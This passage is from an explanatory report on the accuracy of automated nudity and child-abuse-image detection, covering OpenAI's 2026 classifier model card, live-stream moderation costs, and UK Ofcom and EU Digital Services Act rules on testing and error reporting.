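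For sexual content, Bao and colleagues tested only the one-sentence rule against pornography. A rule like Twitch's, which allows a bikini beside a pool but not in a bedroom, would be a much harder test. A multimodal model could at least be given the missing information, since ByteDance already gives UNIVID's smaller version each video's title, region, user profile and speech transcript. But each rewrite of the rule can change the error rates. When TikTok's engineers changed only how they phrased and combined their questions, the ranker's best F1 ranged from 58.5 to 61.3. A platform therefore needs a fixed set of labelled videos on which to test every new wording.

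### Delay and cost in live video

A platform can hold back an uploaded video until the model has checked it, but viewers see a live stream as it happens. KuaiMod's rule of waiting for more than five reports would often delay action until after the broadcast had ended. TikTok's live-stream system judges 20-second clips. It has to wait for each clip to finish, and its slower part then needs about four more seconds, so someone who undresses at the start of a clip could be on screen for about 24 seconds before the system reacts.

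The alternative is to delay the stream slightly and cut out the offending part. *Toward Accessible and Safe Live Streaming Using Distributed Content Filtering with MoQ* (Freeman, 2025) extends a streaming protocol so that other devices can analyse each segment, and viewers skip only the segments that break a rule. This increased the delay by one group of pictures, a run of frames compressed together. Freeman tested it on flashing lights that can trigger seizures, not on nudity, which is much harder to detect. A model that takes four seconds per clip would also need a longer delay.

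Cost is the other constraint, because a live stream produces new material for as long as it lasts. Live.me's 200,000 hours a day would make 36 million 20-second clips. At the prices Yang and colleagues give for short videos, checking all of them would cost about $6,500 a day with UNIVID and $124,000 with Gemini 2.5 Pro. A router that filtered out 97.5 percent of the clips would cut the Gemini cost to about $3,100 a day, plus the cost of the router.

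VModA would need far more compute, because an image leaves the process early only if the system finds a violation, and the harmless majority goes through every step. At one still every three seconds, an hour of harmless video would need 12,000 answers to the first question alone. A small classifier such as OpenNSFW could check every frame first and pass on the suspicious ones, but its threshold would have to be low, because the larger model would never check a broadcast that the classifier had cleared.

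## OpenAI, 2026: testing an abuse-image classifier before release

Anyone can download a nudity classifier and test it on photographs from the web, as Leu and colleagues did, but outsiders cannot run such tests with images of child sexual abuse because possessing them is a crime in most countries. OpenAI's *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse* (2025) points out that US law does not allow developers to stress-test AI models even with simulated images of this kind. Platforms therefore depend on what developers report about their classifiers, and developers had reported very little. Tech Policy Press' *Why AI Model Cards Are an Urgent Necessity for Child Safety* counts fewer than five commercial classifiers for new abuse images. Most platforms that name an outside supplier use either Thorn's Safer or Google's Content Safety API.

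On 16 November 2026 OpenAI released its own classifier with a model card, a document explaining how a developer built and tested a model. In *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026), ROOST calls the card the first for a classifier of child sexual abuse material (CSAM). ROOST makes free safety software and was OpenAI's launch partner, so it had an interest in the release going well. The card (OpenAI, 2026) covers definitions and data, an offline test, results by demographic group, an online test, trials by partner companies and the choice of launch version.

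The classifier looks for abuse images that nobody has identified before, since hash matching already finds copies of known ones. It scores how likely each image is to show abuse and gives a separate signal for whether an abuse image may be AI-generated.

### Definitions, labels and the offline test

OpenAI defines its categories in the model card. The images came from the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), the US non-profit that receives companies' reports of suspected abuse. Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026) write in *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* that a partnership with NCMEC let OpenAI train and evaluate the model on images from past cases, which NCMEC restricts access to.

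Past cases are much better ground truth than the account bans in the Live.me study, which could have been for any offence. But past cases include only abuse that someone noticed and reported. If some kinds of abuse image rarely reach NCMEC, they will also be rare in the test, and the measured recall will barely reflect how well the classifier detects them.

OpenAI also describes deduplication, the removal of repeated images. Without it, copies of one picture could end up in both the training set and the test set, and the model's score would include pictures it had already seen. If 300 of 1,000 test images were such copies, and the model caught all of them but only 80 percent of the other 700, its measured recall would be 86 percent. A platform that already uses hash matching to catch known images would get only 80 percent recall from the classifier on the rest.

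For the offline test, OpenAI used images it had kept out of training. Rodriguez and colleagues say the card gives substantial detail on how precision and recall trade off, which an operator needs to choose a threshold. ROOST adds that OpenAI reports results for both photographs and AI-generated images, and that the classifier does worse on images of the youngest children.

### Missed images by race

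The most worrying published figures are the detection rates by race. The main signal flagged about 61.3 percent of the abuse images tagged as Black, compared with 84.5 to 90.3 percent of those in the other racial groups. It therefore missed about 38.7 percent of the images tagged as Black, two and a half to four times the rate for the other groups.

An overall recall figure would hide most of this. If one test image in ten were tagged as Black and the classifier caught 88 percent of the rest, its overall recall would be about 85 percent.

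Chance is unlikely to explain the gap. Even if the test had contained only 31 images tagged as Black, of which the classifier caught 19, the 95 percent interval would run from about 42 to 78 percent, and its upper end would still be below the lowest figure for any other group. Other differences between the images could explain part of the gap. If the images tagged as Black showed younger children on average, for instance, the classifier's weakness on young children would lower that group's rate too. The tags are also crude, and Rodriguez and colleagues note that US racial categories do not measure physical appearance.

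The audit by Leu and colleagues could not have found a disparity like this because it did not measure misses. OpenAI's classifier is a different model for a different task, but its figures show why a test should measure both misses and false alarms for each group.

Rodriguez and colleagues give OpenAI credit for publishing the gap and expect it to investigate the causes and show improvement. No other developer publishes comparable figures, so outsiders can't tell whether rival tools are better or worse. Co-author Camille François works at ROOST, but the criticism of the detection rates doesn't depend on that connection.

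### The test on real uploads

OpenAI then evaluated the classifier on images that users had uploaded. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026), OpenAI estimated that the new classifier would flag 48 percent fewer images than its existing tool while finding roughly the same number of abusive ones. The existing tool was presumably Thorn's classifier, which OpenAI was running on uploads in September 2025.

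The second half of the headline, that a flagged image was about twice as likely to show abuse, follows from the first. If the old tool made *F* flags and *A* of them were correct, then:

old precision = A / F

new precision = A / (0.52 × F) = 1.92 × old precision

If the new tool found just as many abuse images, precision rose by a factor of 1 divided by 0.52, or about 1.92. Since it found only "roughly" as many, the true factor may be slightly lower. If it found 95 percent as many, the factor would be 1.83.

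The calculation gives a ratio and leaves the precision itself open. For every 1,000 images that the old tool sent to reviewers, the new one sends 520, and the number of wrong flags among them depends on where the old tool started:

| Old precision | New precision | Wrong flags, old tool | Wrong flags, new tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.9% | 990 | 510 |
| 10% | 19% | 900 | 420 |
| 30% | 58% | 700 | 220 |
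| 50% | 96% | 500 | 20 |

The old tool's precision cannot have been much above 52 percent, or the new tool's would exceed 100 percent. So at least about 48 percent of the old tool's flags were wrong. The 48 percent reduction is also almost entirely in harmless images. Reviewers will see about as many abuse images as before, and the main benefits are less work and fewer private photographs seen by strangers.

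When two tools are compared on the same traffic, reviewers need to look only at the images that at least one tool flagged, which are a tiny part of all uploads. But the count leaves out abuse images that both tools missed, so two tools that each found 600 of 1,000 abuse images would produce the same result as two that each found 950. Two tools could also find the same number of images without finding the same ones. The new classifier could find fewer images of Black children than the old one and more of other children, with an unchanged total.

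### Why live precision differs from test precision

ROOST says OpenAI explains in the card why precision on a held-out test set can be very different from precision on real traffic. The main reason is that abuse images are common in a test set built from past cases and very rare among ordinary uploads.

The harmless images also differ, because developers choose the ones in a test set, while users upload whatever they have, including screenshots, medical pictures and holiday photographs of their own children. A service with many family albums will therefore get more false alarms than one where people mostly upload spreadsheets, even if abuse is equally rare on both. Running hash matching first also changes the mixture, because it removes the known abuse images and leaves the classifier with the new ones.

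The 48 percent figure has the same limitation. AiSeek's *OpenAI image-detection tool cuts human reviews by 48%* (2026) reports that the test used images uploaded to ChatGPT and that other services may see different results.

### Trials by partner companies

Three companies tried the classifier early, and Newsroom America gives one result for each. Each company measured something different:

| Company | Result | What it measures |
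|---|---|---|
| fal | reviewers confirmed 72% of high-confidence flags as new abuse images | precision at a high threshold |
| invideo AI | one in four flagged cases led to a ban | how often a flag ended in enforcement |
| SafetyKit | the classifier detected 90% of cases involving sexualised drawings or animations of children | recall for one kind of image |

The result from fal, which hosts AI image and video generators, is the most relevant to moderators. Of the most confident flags, 72 percent turned out to be new abuse images, although some of the rest may have shown known abuse images or other forbidden material. If one image in 100,000 showed abuse and the classifier had 90 percent recall, that precision would require a false-positive rate of about one in 290,000. Either abuse images are much more common on fal than one in 100,000, or the high-confidence threshold is extremely strict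 and misses many of them.

The figure from invideo AI, a video-making service, is harder to interpret. A case may have ended without a ban because the image was harmless, the reviewers were unsure, or the company chose a milder penalty. SafetyKit, which sells moderation software, did not report a false-alarm rate for harmless drawings, and a detector that flagged every cartoon would reach 100 percent recall. Tumblr's experience with line drawings makes false alarms a real concern.

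Newsroom America reports no sample sizes. If fal's 72 percent came from 18 confirmed flags out of 25, the true precision could be anywhere from about 50 to almost 90 percent. If it came from 720 out of 1,000, the true precision would be between 69 and 75 percent.

### Choosing the version to launch

In the card, OpenAI treats choosing the launch version as a separate step. The order of the steps matters because choosing a version by its test score can inflate that score. Suppose a developer has five versions that each truly catch 85 percent of abuse images, and tests them all on the same 1,000 images. Their results will vary by about one percentage point by chance, and the best result will be about 86.3 percent on average. Publishing that score would slightly overstate the version's recall, and the error would be larger with a smaller test set or more versions.

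The developer can remove this effect by testing the chosen version again on images not used in the choice. Live uploads and partners' trials can supply these images if the developer has not already used them to choose the version.

Ranking versions of the classifier also requires deciding which errors matter most. The online comparison held the number of abuse images found roughly constant and counted each version's flags, which makes sense when people review every flag. This method doesn't account for which children appear in the missed images, so a developer would also have to set a minimum detection rate for each group of children.

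### Intended use, human review and video

OpenAI offers the classifier for free, but only to organisations it has vetted. ROOST says that approval requires a way to review flagged images and report them to NCMEC. ROOST's free review software, Coop, provides both and connects to the classifier. According to AiSeek, OpenAI says that a score alone cannot establish that an image shows abuse, and that experts must look at it. The score and the AI-generation signal can help them decide which images to open first.

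OpenAI's *CSAM guidance* for developers also recommends human review of high-confidence or high-severity signals, and training that covers the limits of any automated system. It warns that OpenAI's general moderation service is no substitute, because the service's category for sexual content involving minors works only on text.

A larger gap is that OpenAI had not tested the classifier on video before releasing it, according to ROOST. An operator could score sampled frames, but would have no measured error rate for the results. Motion blur and poor light in a webcam stream may lower the detection rate, but without a test nobody knows by how much, or whether the gap between racial groups would widen.

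Some harm also can't be seen in any single frame. In *Moderation in Real Time* (McDowell, 2026), the video-generation company Runway says it checks frames while a generated video streams to the user, then checks the whole video before the user can download it, because a frame can seem fine alone but be a problem in context. An image classifier never receives chat messages, such as the requests to undress that viewers sent on Live.me. OpenAI therefore advises services with live streaming to combine methods such as hash matching, image or video classifiers and text signals.

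### When a flag leads to the police

A wrong flag for child abuse can start a criminal investigation, while one for adult nudity may lead to a removed post or account. In 2025 OpenAI said its child safety team reported every instance of abuse material to NCMEC and immediately banned the account. Human experts looked at content only after a classifier had flagged it, so they could correct false alarms but not catch material the classifier missed.

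Google's ban of a father in San Francisco shows that human review can fail to correct a false alarm. Kashmir Hill reported the case in The New York Times in August 2022 and identified him only as Mark. In February 2021 his toddler had an infection, and a nurse asked for photographs before a video consultation. Mark's phone copied them to his Google account, where Google's software flagged them. Two days after he took the pictures, Google disabled the account, and he lost his email, contacts and phone number. San Francisco police obtained the contents of the account, investigated him and concluded that no crime had occurred. Google still refused to restore the account.

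Google's head of child safety operations told Hill that reviewers had seen no rash or redness in the photographs, and that a later search of the account had found a video that Google also considered problematic. The reviewers did not have the nurse's message, which explained the pictures. Google could have learned of it by asking the father before the ban or by considering the police's finding during an appeal, but not by using a more accurate classifier.

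Precision still matters when people check every flag, because reviewers make mistakes. Suppose a service reviews 10,000 flags and its reviewers wrongly confirm 1 percent of the harmless images. If a quarter of the flags are correct, 7,500 are wrong and the service reports about 75 innocent users. If 72 percent are correct, it reports about 28. Raising the threshold would reduce these numbers further, but the service would also miss more abuse images, including some that might have helped the police find the children in them.

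OpenAI now uses a milder penalty when someone tries to find abuse material through ChatGPT. The company shows a warning, deletes the conversation and suspends access for 24 hours, according to Newsroom America. Repeated violations can lead to longer suspensions, account closure or a report to the authorities. If the system has misunderstood someone, that person loses a day's access, and OpenAI can review the case before doing anything that is hard to undo.

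## UK and EU rules on the accuracy of automated detection

OpenAI chose how to test its classifier and which results to publish. Regulators in the UK and the European Union have begun to set rules for testing detectors and reporting their accuracy. In the UK, a detection tool must pass an accuracy assessment before the regulator can order a platform to use it. In the EU, a platform may use any detector, but it must report how often the detector makes mistakes, give users reasons when it restricts their posts, and let them complain.

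The UK assessment applies only to tools that detect terrorism and child sexual abuse content, while the EU duties apply to almost anything a platform removes, including a video of someone in a bikini.

### Two UK powers

Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, enforces the Online Safety Act 2023. Ofcom's *Accreditation for terrorism/CSEA content detection technology Annexes 1-3* (2026) explains the two ways in which it can make platforms use detection software. (CSEA stands for child sexual exploitation and abuse.)

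Providers usually comply with the UK's Online Safety Act by following a Code of Practice, a set of recommended measures. The Act treats a provider that follows the code as having met its duties. A provider that takes other measures must record how they meet those duties. A code may recommend "proactive technology", which includes software that looks for illegal content without waiting for a report, but not its use to scan private communications.

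Ofcom can also send a single company a Technology Notice, which can require it to use a tool that Ofcom has accredited or to make its best efforts to develop or find a suitable one. For child abuse material, the notice can extend to private messages. The company may comply by using the tool alone or together with human moderators. Before issuing a notice, Ofcom must obtain a report from a skilled person, warn the company and hear its response, and satisfy itself that the notice is necessary and proportionate (Ofcom, 2026).

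Only Technology Notices depend on accreditation. A platform that follows a code can use a tool that nobody has accredited.

Ofcom consulted on the accuracy standards from December 2024 to March 2025 and sent its advice to the government on 8 May 2026. The government published the final *Minimum standards of accuracy in the detection of terrorism and CSEA content* (2026) on 4 September. Ofcom had not announced any accredited tool by mid-November, according to Martin's *UK leaves client-side scanning out of new child safety rules* (2026). Ofcom cannot order a platform to use a particular tool until it accredits one.

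### What the audit examines

The draft standards are in Ofcom's *Accreditation for terrorism/CSEA content detection technology Annex 10* (2026). A developer submits written evidence about its tool, and Ofcom or an appointed assessor grades the evidence under four principles:

- Technical performance covers test results, the quality of the test data, and whether the results are reproducible and agree with expert human judgement.
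- Fairness covers checks for bias, the handling of data, and whether Ofcom and the companies using the tool can understand its decisions.
- Robustness covers security, reliability over time and resistance to people who try to fool the tool.
- Maintainability covers updates, monitoring and customer feedback.

Each principle has three to five objectives, 16 in all, and the assessor asks several questions about each objective. An answer earns 5 points if its evidence is robust and comprehensive, 1 point if the evidence has notable limitations, and nothing if it is missing or appears misleading. The score for an objective is the points earned as a percentage of the maximum:

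score = 100 × points earned / (5 × number of questions)

The objective on performance metrics needs a score of at least 80, and every other objective needs at least 40. Each principle also needs at least 60, calculated from all the questions under it. The developer needs an overall score of at least 60, with weights of 30 percent for each of the first three principles and 10 percent for maintainability. This last condition is redundant, because the weighted average is always at least 60 when all four principles score at least 60.

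If an objective had ten questions, a developer would need robust answers to eight of them to reach 80, but could reach 40 with three robust answers and seven limited ones.

These scores rate the evidence for a tool, so a score of 80 does not mean that the tool is right 80 percent of the time. The draft sets no maximum false-positive rate, but the developer must measure the tool's false-positive rate and "other appropriate performance metrics" and show that the results make the tool suitable for its intended setting. The assessor decides what counts as suitable.

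That judgement can greatly affect how many harmless images are flagged. Suppose a platform checks 100 million images, of which 1,000 show abuse, with a tool that has 90 percent recall. The tool would flag 900 abuse images. It would also flag about 100,000 harmless ones at a false-positive rate of 0.1 percent, or about 1,000 at a rate of 0.001 percent. A developer could document its testing equally well at either rate.

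Ofcom had good reason to require the false-positive rate because, unlike precision, it does not vary with prevalence. But it does depend on which harmless images are in the test, as Freepik's detector showed, so a developer who tests on landscapes will report a much lower rate than one who tests on family photographs.

The fairness principle similarly calls for demographic checks and evidence that attempts to reduce bias have worked, but it sets no limit on the gap between groups. A classifier with a racial gap as wide as the one in OpenAI's could still pass if its developer had documented the gap and made measurable progress in reducing it, while a developer that had never looked for a gap would do worse.

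### Why Ofcom rejected mandatory independent testing

In December 2024 Ofcom asked whether a tool that passed the audit should also have to pass an independent performance test. Ofcom or an outside assessor would have run all tools of the same type on the same images. Developers would not have chosen the test set or known the results in advance.

Ofcom decided against the test for legal, technical and financial reasons, according to MLex's *UK regulator sets out standards for online child abuse, terrorism detection tools* (2026). Ofcom or its assessor would have had to obtain and maintain a collection of illegal material. The National Crime Agency (NCA) asked who could legally supply, check and store such images. OpenAI avoided this problem by working with NCMEC, but most developers have no such partner.

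Ofcom also wanted the standards to be no higher than necessary, because if no tool passed, it could not order any platform to use one. This is a reasonable concern about the power to issue such orders, but it has little bearing on whether an audit can tell an accurate tool from an inaccurate one.

The drawback of the decision is that developers test their own tools and Ofcom checks only their documentation. Results from different developers will also be hard to compare. ShieldGemma-2, for example, has conflicting F1 scores on a single benchmark.

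Respondents had proposed a compromise: Ofcom would name the test datasets and developers would run the tests. Ofcom's *Accreditation for terrorism/CSEA content detection technology Annex 7* (2026) gives the objection that there is no straightforward way to know whether a developer ran such a test honestly or processed the data to improve the result. The same is true of every test result that developers submit to the audit, and a misleading answer is denied points only if the assessor notices it.

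Ofcom has committed only to considering, case by case, whether to test the tool independently on the platform before issuing a notice. Such a test would be more informative than one on a shared dataset in one respect, because it would use the platform's own mixture of harmless images. If Ofcom always ran it, the lack of an earlier test would matter much less.

### What respondents objected to

Most of the opposition concerned encryption. Of more than 800 responses, 782 came from a campaign by the Open Rights Group, a digital-rights organisation. In an end-to-end encrypted chat, only the sender and the recipient can read the messages, so a detector has to run on one of their devices or the service has to weaken the encryption. X, the social network, argued against accrediting tools for encrypted services, saying that scanning could not work without compromising the encryption. Several groups,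 including Big Brother Watch, wanted accreditation to include a human rights assessment.

Ofcom replied that it would weigh privacy and freedom of expression when it considered a particular notice, because only then would it know the service, the content and the tool involved. It declined to rule out any type of technology in advance. This approach has some logic, since an image classifier is equally accurate on an encrypted and a public service if it processes the same images. But it also means that accreditation does not address the objection most users raised.

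Other respondents found the standards vague. The NCA said this about the objective on secure development, and another respondent could not see how anyone would measure "consistent performance over time". Ofcom responded by publishing sample questions and examples of suitable evidence, but it kept the wording general because the standards have to cover many technologies, from hash matching to classifiers.

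The NCA also asked for explicit ratios of harmless to illegal images in test sets. Ofcom agreed that tools would mostly process harmless material and that an independent test should probably reflect this, but it set no ratio for the audit. A developer can therefore submit a precision figure from a test set that was half illegal images, and the assessor will have to recognise that the figure is a poor guide to precision on real uploads.

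X wanted continuous evaluation on its own service. Several other respondents warned that detectors produce false positives because they cannot understand context, and one pointed to errors in shared hash databases, including the one run by the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism, an industry body. Even perfectly accurate hash matching can flag a lawful image if someone has added it to the database. Ofcom said it could require a specific database in a notice and would consider the problem then.

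One respondent raised live video, where a tool has to analyse pictures and sound in real time. Ofcom acknowledged that suitable technology may not exist, and said it did not need to reach a view yet. OpenAI's classifier is not evidence that such technology exists, because the company had not tested it on video before releasing it.

### The decisions of 16 November 2026

The first rules most platforms will face are in the Codes. Ofcom's *Statement* (2026) on its Additional Safety Measures appeared on 16 November, after a consultation from June to October 2025. If Parliament approves the measures, they will take effect in February 2027.

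Ofcom now recommends that certain providers use technology that can detect previously unidentified child abuse images, a task for classifiers rather than hash matching. Martin reports that the measure applies only to large platforms and to content that users share publicly. It does not apply where it would "materially compromise the security" of a service, but high cost or the need to redesign a service is not sufficient grounds for an exemption.

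The statement also extends hash matching for known child abuse images to more services and makes clear that it covers pornography sites where users share content. The UK government's *Crackdown on child sexual abuse material* (2026) describes this in its headline as forcing pornography sites to use the technology, although providers may formally use their own alternative measures. Ofcom also recommends hash matching for terrorism content.

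Ofcom's May *Statement* (2026) had already recommended hash matching for intimate images shared without consent. According to Ofcom, the software also catches similar versions of a listed image. The method suits intimate images well because a victim who submits a picture to a database such as StopNCII has indicated that they did not agree to its publication. A nudity classifier can recognise a naked adult but cannot determine whether that person consented.

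Martin reports that the new measures require all platforms with user-shared content to permanently ban adults whom they discover sharing child abuse material or grooming children. There are exceptions for victims and potentially for people who promptly report unwanted images, since someone could send such an image to get another person banned. An innocent user could therefore permanently lose their account if a reviewer wrongly confirms a false positive, as happened to the father in San Francisco whom Google banned.

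Platforms may judge a whole encrypted group chat by its profile picture, its description or coded terms that British police have reported, even though a harmless member has no control over the picture. Ofcom acknowledged that this could interfere significantly with users' privacy.

Ofcom's *Pushing platforms to go further* (2025) proposed limits on comments, gifts and recording to protect children from grooming through livestreams. In November 2026, Ofcom said it would not set these limits for now because the government's proposed ban on social media for under-16s made them unnecessary. The limits would have restricted the kind of gifts and chat requests that adults had used on Live.me, even when a classifier missed something.

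The decision leaves a gap at least until the government acts. Griffiths (2026), in *Safety duties remain in force and Ofcom expects full compliance*, told providers in August that the government's plans, which include the ban and restrictions on some high-risk features, had not changed their existing duties. Ofcom's *Behavioural Audit of Livestreaming Services* (2026), which studied how the design of these services affects users, is, by its own description, directly relevant to the planned restrictions on children's livestreams. Until those restrictions take effect, a 14-year-old's broadcast will depend on the protections already in the codes.

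### "Accurate, effective and free from bias"

Ofcom's June 2025 proposals went further than the final measures. They would have required providers to assess whether any available tool was "sufficiently accurate, effective and free from bias" to find a range of illegal content on their service, including child abuse, fraud and suicide content, and to deploy it if so.

The three criteria correspond roughly to a low false-positive rate, high recall and similar error rates for different groups. A provider has to trade the first two against each other when it sets the detection threshold, and no detector meets the third perfectly. Compliance therefore depends on the word "sufficiently", which has no numerical definition.

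Two providers acting in good faith could draw opposite conclusions from the same test results. If a detector has 60 percent recall and 75 percent precision, a platform with enough reviewers might consider it good enough, since three in four flags would be correct. A platform that planned to act on flags automatically might reject it, since one in four flags would wrongly penalise a user. A reluctant provider could also cite the false flags as a reason to do nothing.

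A fixed accuracy threshold would also have problems, because the same detector's precision varies between platforms and more false alarms are tolerable when a human checks the results. Requiring each provider to publish the precision and recall it measures on its own traffic would be a better remedy for the vagueness, because outsiders could then judge its decision.

Even if the tools were excellent, the scheme would still be open to the criticism that it is intrusive. Software would have to examine everyone's public posts to find a few illegal ones, and reviewers would see some of the harmless posts that it flagged. The Act limits this intrusion by barring Ofcom from recommending such scanning of private communications in its codes, but the bar does not apply to Technology Notices. Martin notes that Ofcom said it has no power under the Act to regulate devices. It therefore left out client-side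 scanning, which checks messages on the user's phone before the app encrypts them.

Ofcom has since narrowed its plans, dropping automatic fraud detection and saying it had "a high degree of confidence" only in detection tools for child abuse images. It will consult in spring 2027 on proactive technology for a broader range of harms. Outsiders cannot easily check whether its confidence in the image tools is justified, because developers other than OpenAI have published little about their tools.

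### What the Digital Services Act requires

The EU's Digital Services Act, which has applied to platforms of all sizes since February 2024, lets each platform choose its own detector. Article 8 bars governments and courts from imposing a general obligation on providers to monitor what users store or transmit, or to actively look for signs of illegal activity. Platforms may still scan on their own initiative, and a law or court can impose narrower duties, such as removing a particular image.

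Article 15 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires providers to report at least once a year on their automated moderation, including its purpose, "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error", and any safeguards. Small companies are exempt. Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must report twice a year and break down the accuracy indicators by official EU language. This breakdown reveals little about a nudity classifier, though it makes sense for hate speech. Error rates by gender and skin tone would be far more useful for nudity classifiers, but the Act does not require them.

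Article 17 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires a hosting service to give users a statement of reasons when it restricts their content or account because the content is illegal or breaks the service's terms. Restrictions include hiding a post, reducing its reach, suspending a broadcaster and stopping payments. In the statement, the service must identify the rule and the facts, say whether it used software to detect the content or help make the decision, and explain how to challenge the decision. A broadcaster who learns only that a stream contained "sexual content" cannot tell whether the problem was a camera angle, a swimsuit or a picture on the wall. All but the smallest platforms must also send these statements, without personal data, to the European Commission's public database.

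Article 20 gives users at least six months to complain to the platform, free of charge. Qualified staff must supervise the decisions, which may not be made solely by automated means. This would have helped Tumblr's users, though it would not have solved the problem of abandoned blogs. Complaints may also reveal some misses, because people who reported a post can complain when the platform leaves it up. Few people will do so on a live-streaming app where viewers enjoy the sexual broadcasts.

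The largest platforms also have to assess the risks of their services every year, including the effect of their moderation systems on freedom of expression, and pay for an independent audit of their compliance. Because this audit happens while the system is in use, a wrongly suspended broadcaster can lose an evening's audience before anyone examines the classifier, and a successful complaint restores only the account.

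The UK and EU approaches may come to use some of the same evidence. Google asked Ofcom to align its accreditation scheme with measures that platforms already report, citing the EU's accuracy indicators, and Ofcom agreed that these measures could support an application. But they would be useful only if the assessor knew exactly what the platform had counted.

### Published error rates

Article 15 does not define accuracy or error, and the choice of definition can change the result enormously. Suppose a platform's software checks 10 million videos, of which 25,000 break a rule. It removes 25,000 videos, 20,000 of them correctly. Users appeal against 1,000 of the correct removals and 1,000 of the wrong ones, and reviewers decide every appeal correctly. All of these are "error rates" for the same software:

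| What the platform counts | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Successful appeals, out of all appeals | 1,000 / 2,000 | 50% |
| Wrong removals, out of all removals | 5,000 / 25,000 | 20% |
| Missed violations, out of all violations | 5,000 / 25,000 | 20% |
| Successful appeals, out of all removals | 1,000 / 25,000 | 4% |
| All mistakes, out of all videos | 10,000 / 10,000,000 | 0.1% |
| Wrong removals, out of all harmless videos | 5,000 / 9,975,000 | 0.05% |

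The company could truthfully report 99.9 percent accuracy, although one removal in five was wrong and one violation in five stayed up.

Figures that video companies have already published differ in just this way:

| Company | Published figure | What counts as an error |
|---|---|---|
| TikTok, last quarter of 2025 | 8.8% of suspended live sessions | a suspension that TikTok later reversed |
| TikTok, live-stream classifier, 2025 | 10% of flags at the threshold for automatic action | a flag on a stream that broke no rule |
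| ByteDance, UNIVID, 2026 | 22.3% "overkill" | a wrongful action, not defined further |
| Kuaishou, KuaiMod, 2025 | 1.9% of harmless test videos | a flag on a harmless video |

TikTok's first figure comes from its regular enforcement statistics and the others come from papers by company engineers, so the Digital Services Act did not govern any of them. All the figures cover every kind of violation, so none is an error rate for nudity alone.

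The 1.9 percent for Kuaishou's model is a share of harmless videos, while the TikTok figures are shares of suspensions or flags, so having the lowest figure of the four doesn't show that the model is the most accurate. On a platform where violations are rare, most of its flags would still be wrong.

The 8.8 percent for TikTok's live sessions depends on how many broadcasters appealed and how generously TikTok reviewed their appeals. If TikTok made appeals harder, the figure would fall even if the classifier had not improved. The 10 percent comes from a test, so it does not depend on appeals, but it holds only for the threshold TikTok chose. ByteDance's 22.3 percent comes from a simulation, not live traffic.

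The Commission has introduced common templates for the reports under the Act, which make the figures easier to find. The figures would be comparable only if the companies also sampled content in the same way and had people label it against similar rules. Even then, a platform that bans bikinis and one that allows them would be counting different things.

### Lawful adult content

Much of what a nudity classifier flags is legal. Whether the law protects a wrongly flagged broadcaster therefore depends on which rule applies:

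| Rule | Child abuse images | Intimate images shared without consent | Lawful adult nudity |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK accuracy standards for Technology Notices | yes | no | no |
| UK recommendation to detect new images | yes | no | no |
| UK recommendation on hash matching | yes | yes | no |
| EU duties on error rates, reasons and complaints | yes | yes | yes, if the platform restricts it |

The Online Safety Act also requires services that allow lawful pornography to keep children from seeing it, usually by checking ages. Services that ban it need some way to find it and may well use a nudity classifier, but the 2026 accuracy standards do not apply to that classifier.

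In the EU, a streamer who is cut off because a platform's software mistook her swimsuit for underwear is entitled to a reason, to know whether software was involved, and to make a complaint that is not decided by software alone. A UK streamer in the same position cannot rely on Ofcom's accuracy standards, because her stream was never suspected of being illegal. Neither the EU nor the UK sets a legal maximum for a classifier's false-positive rate.
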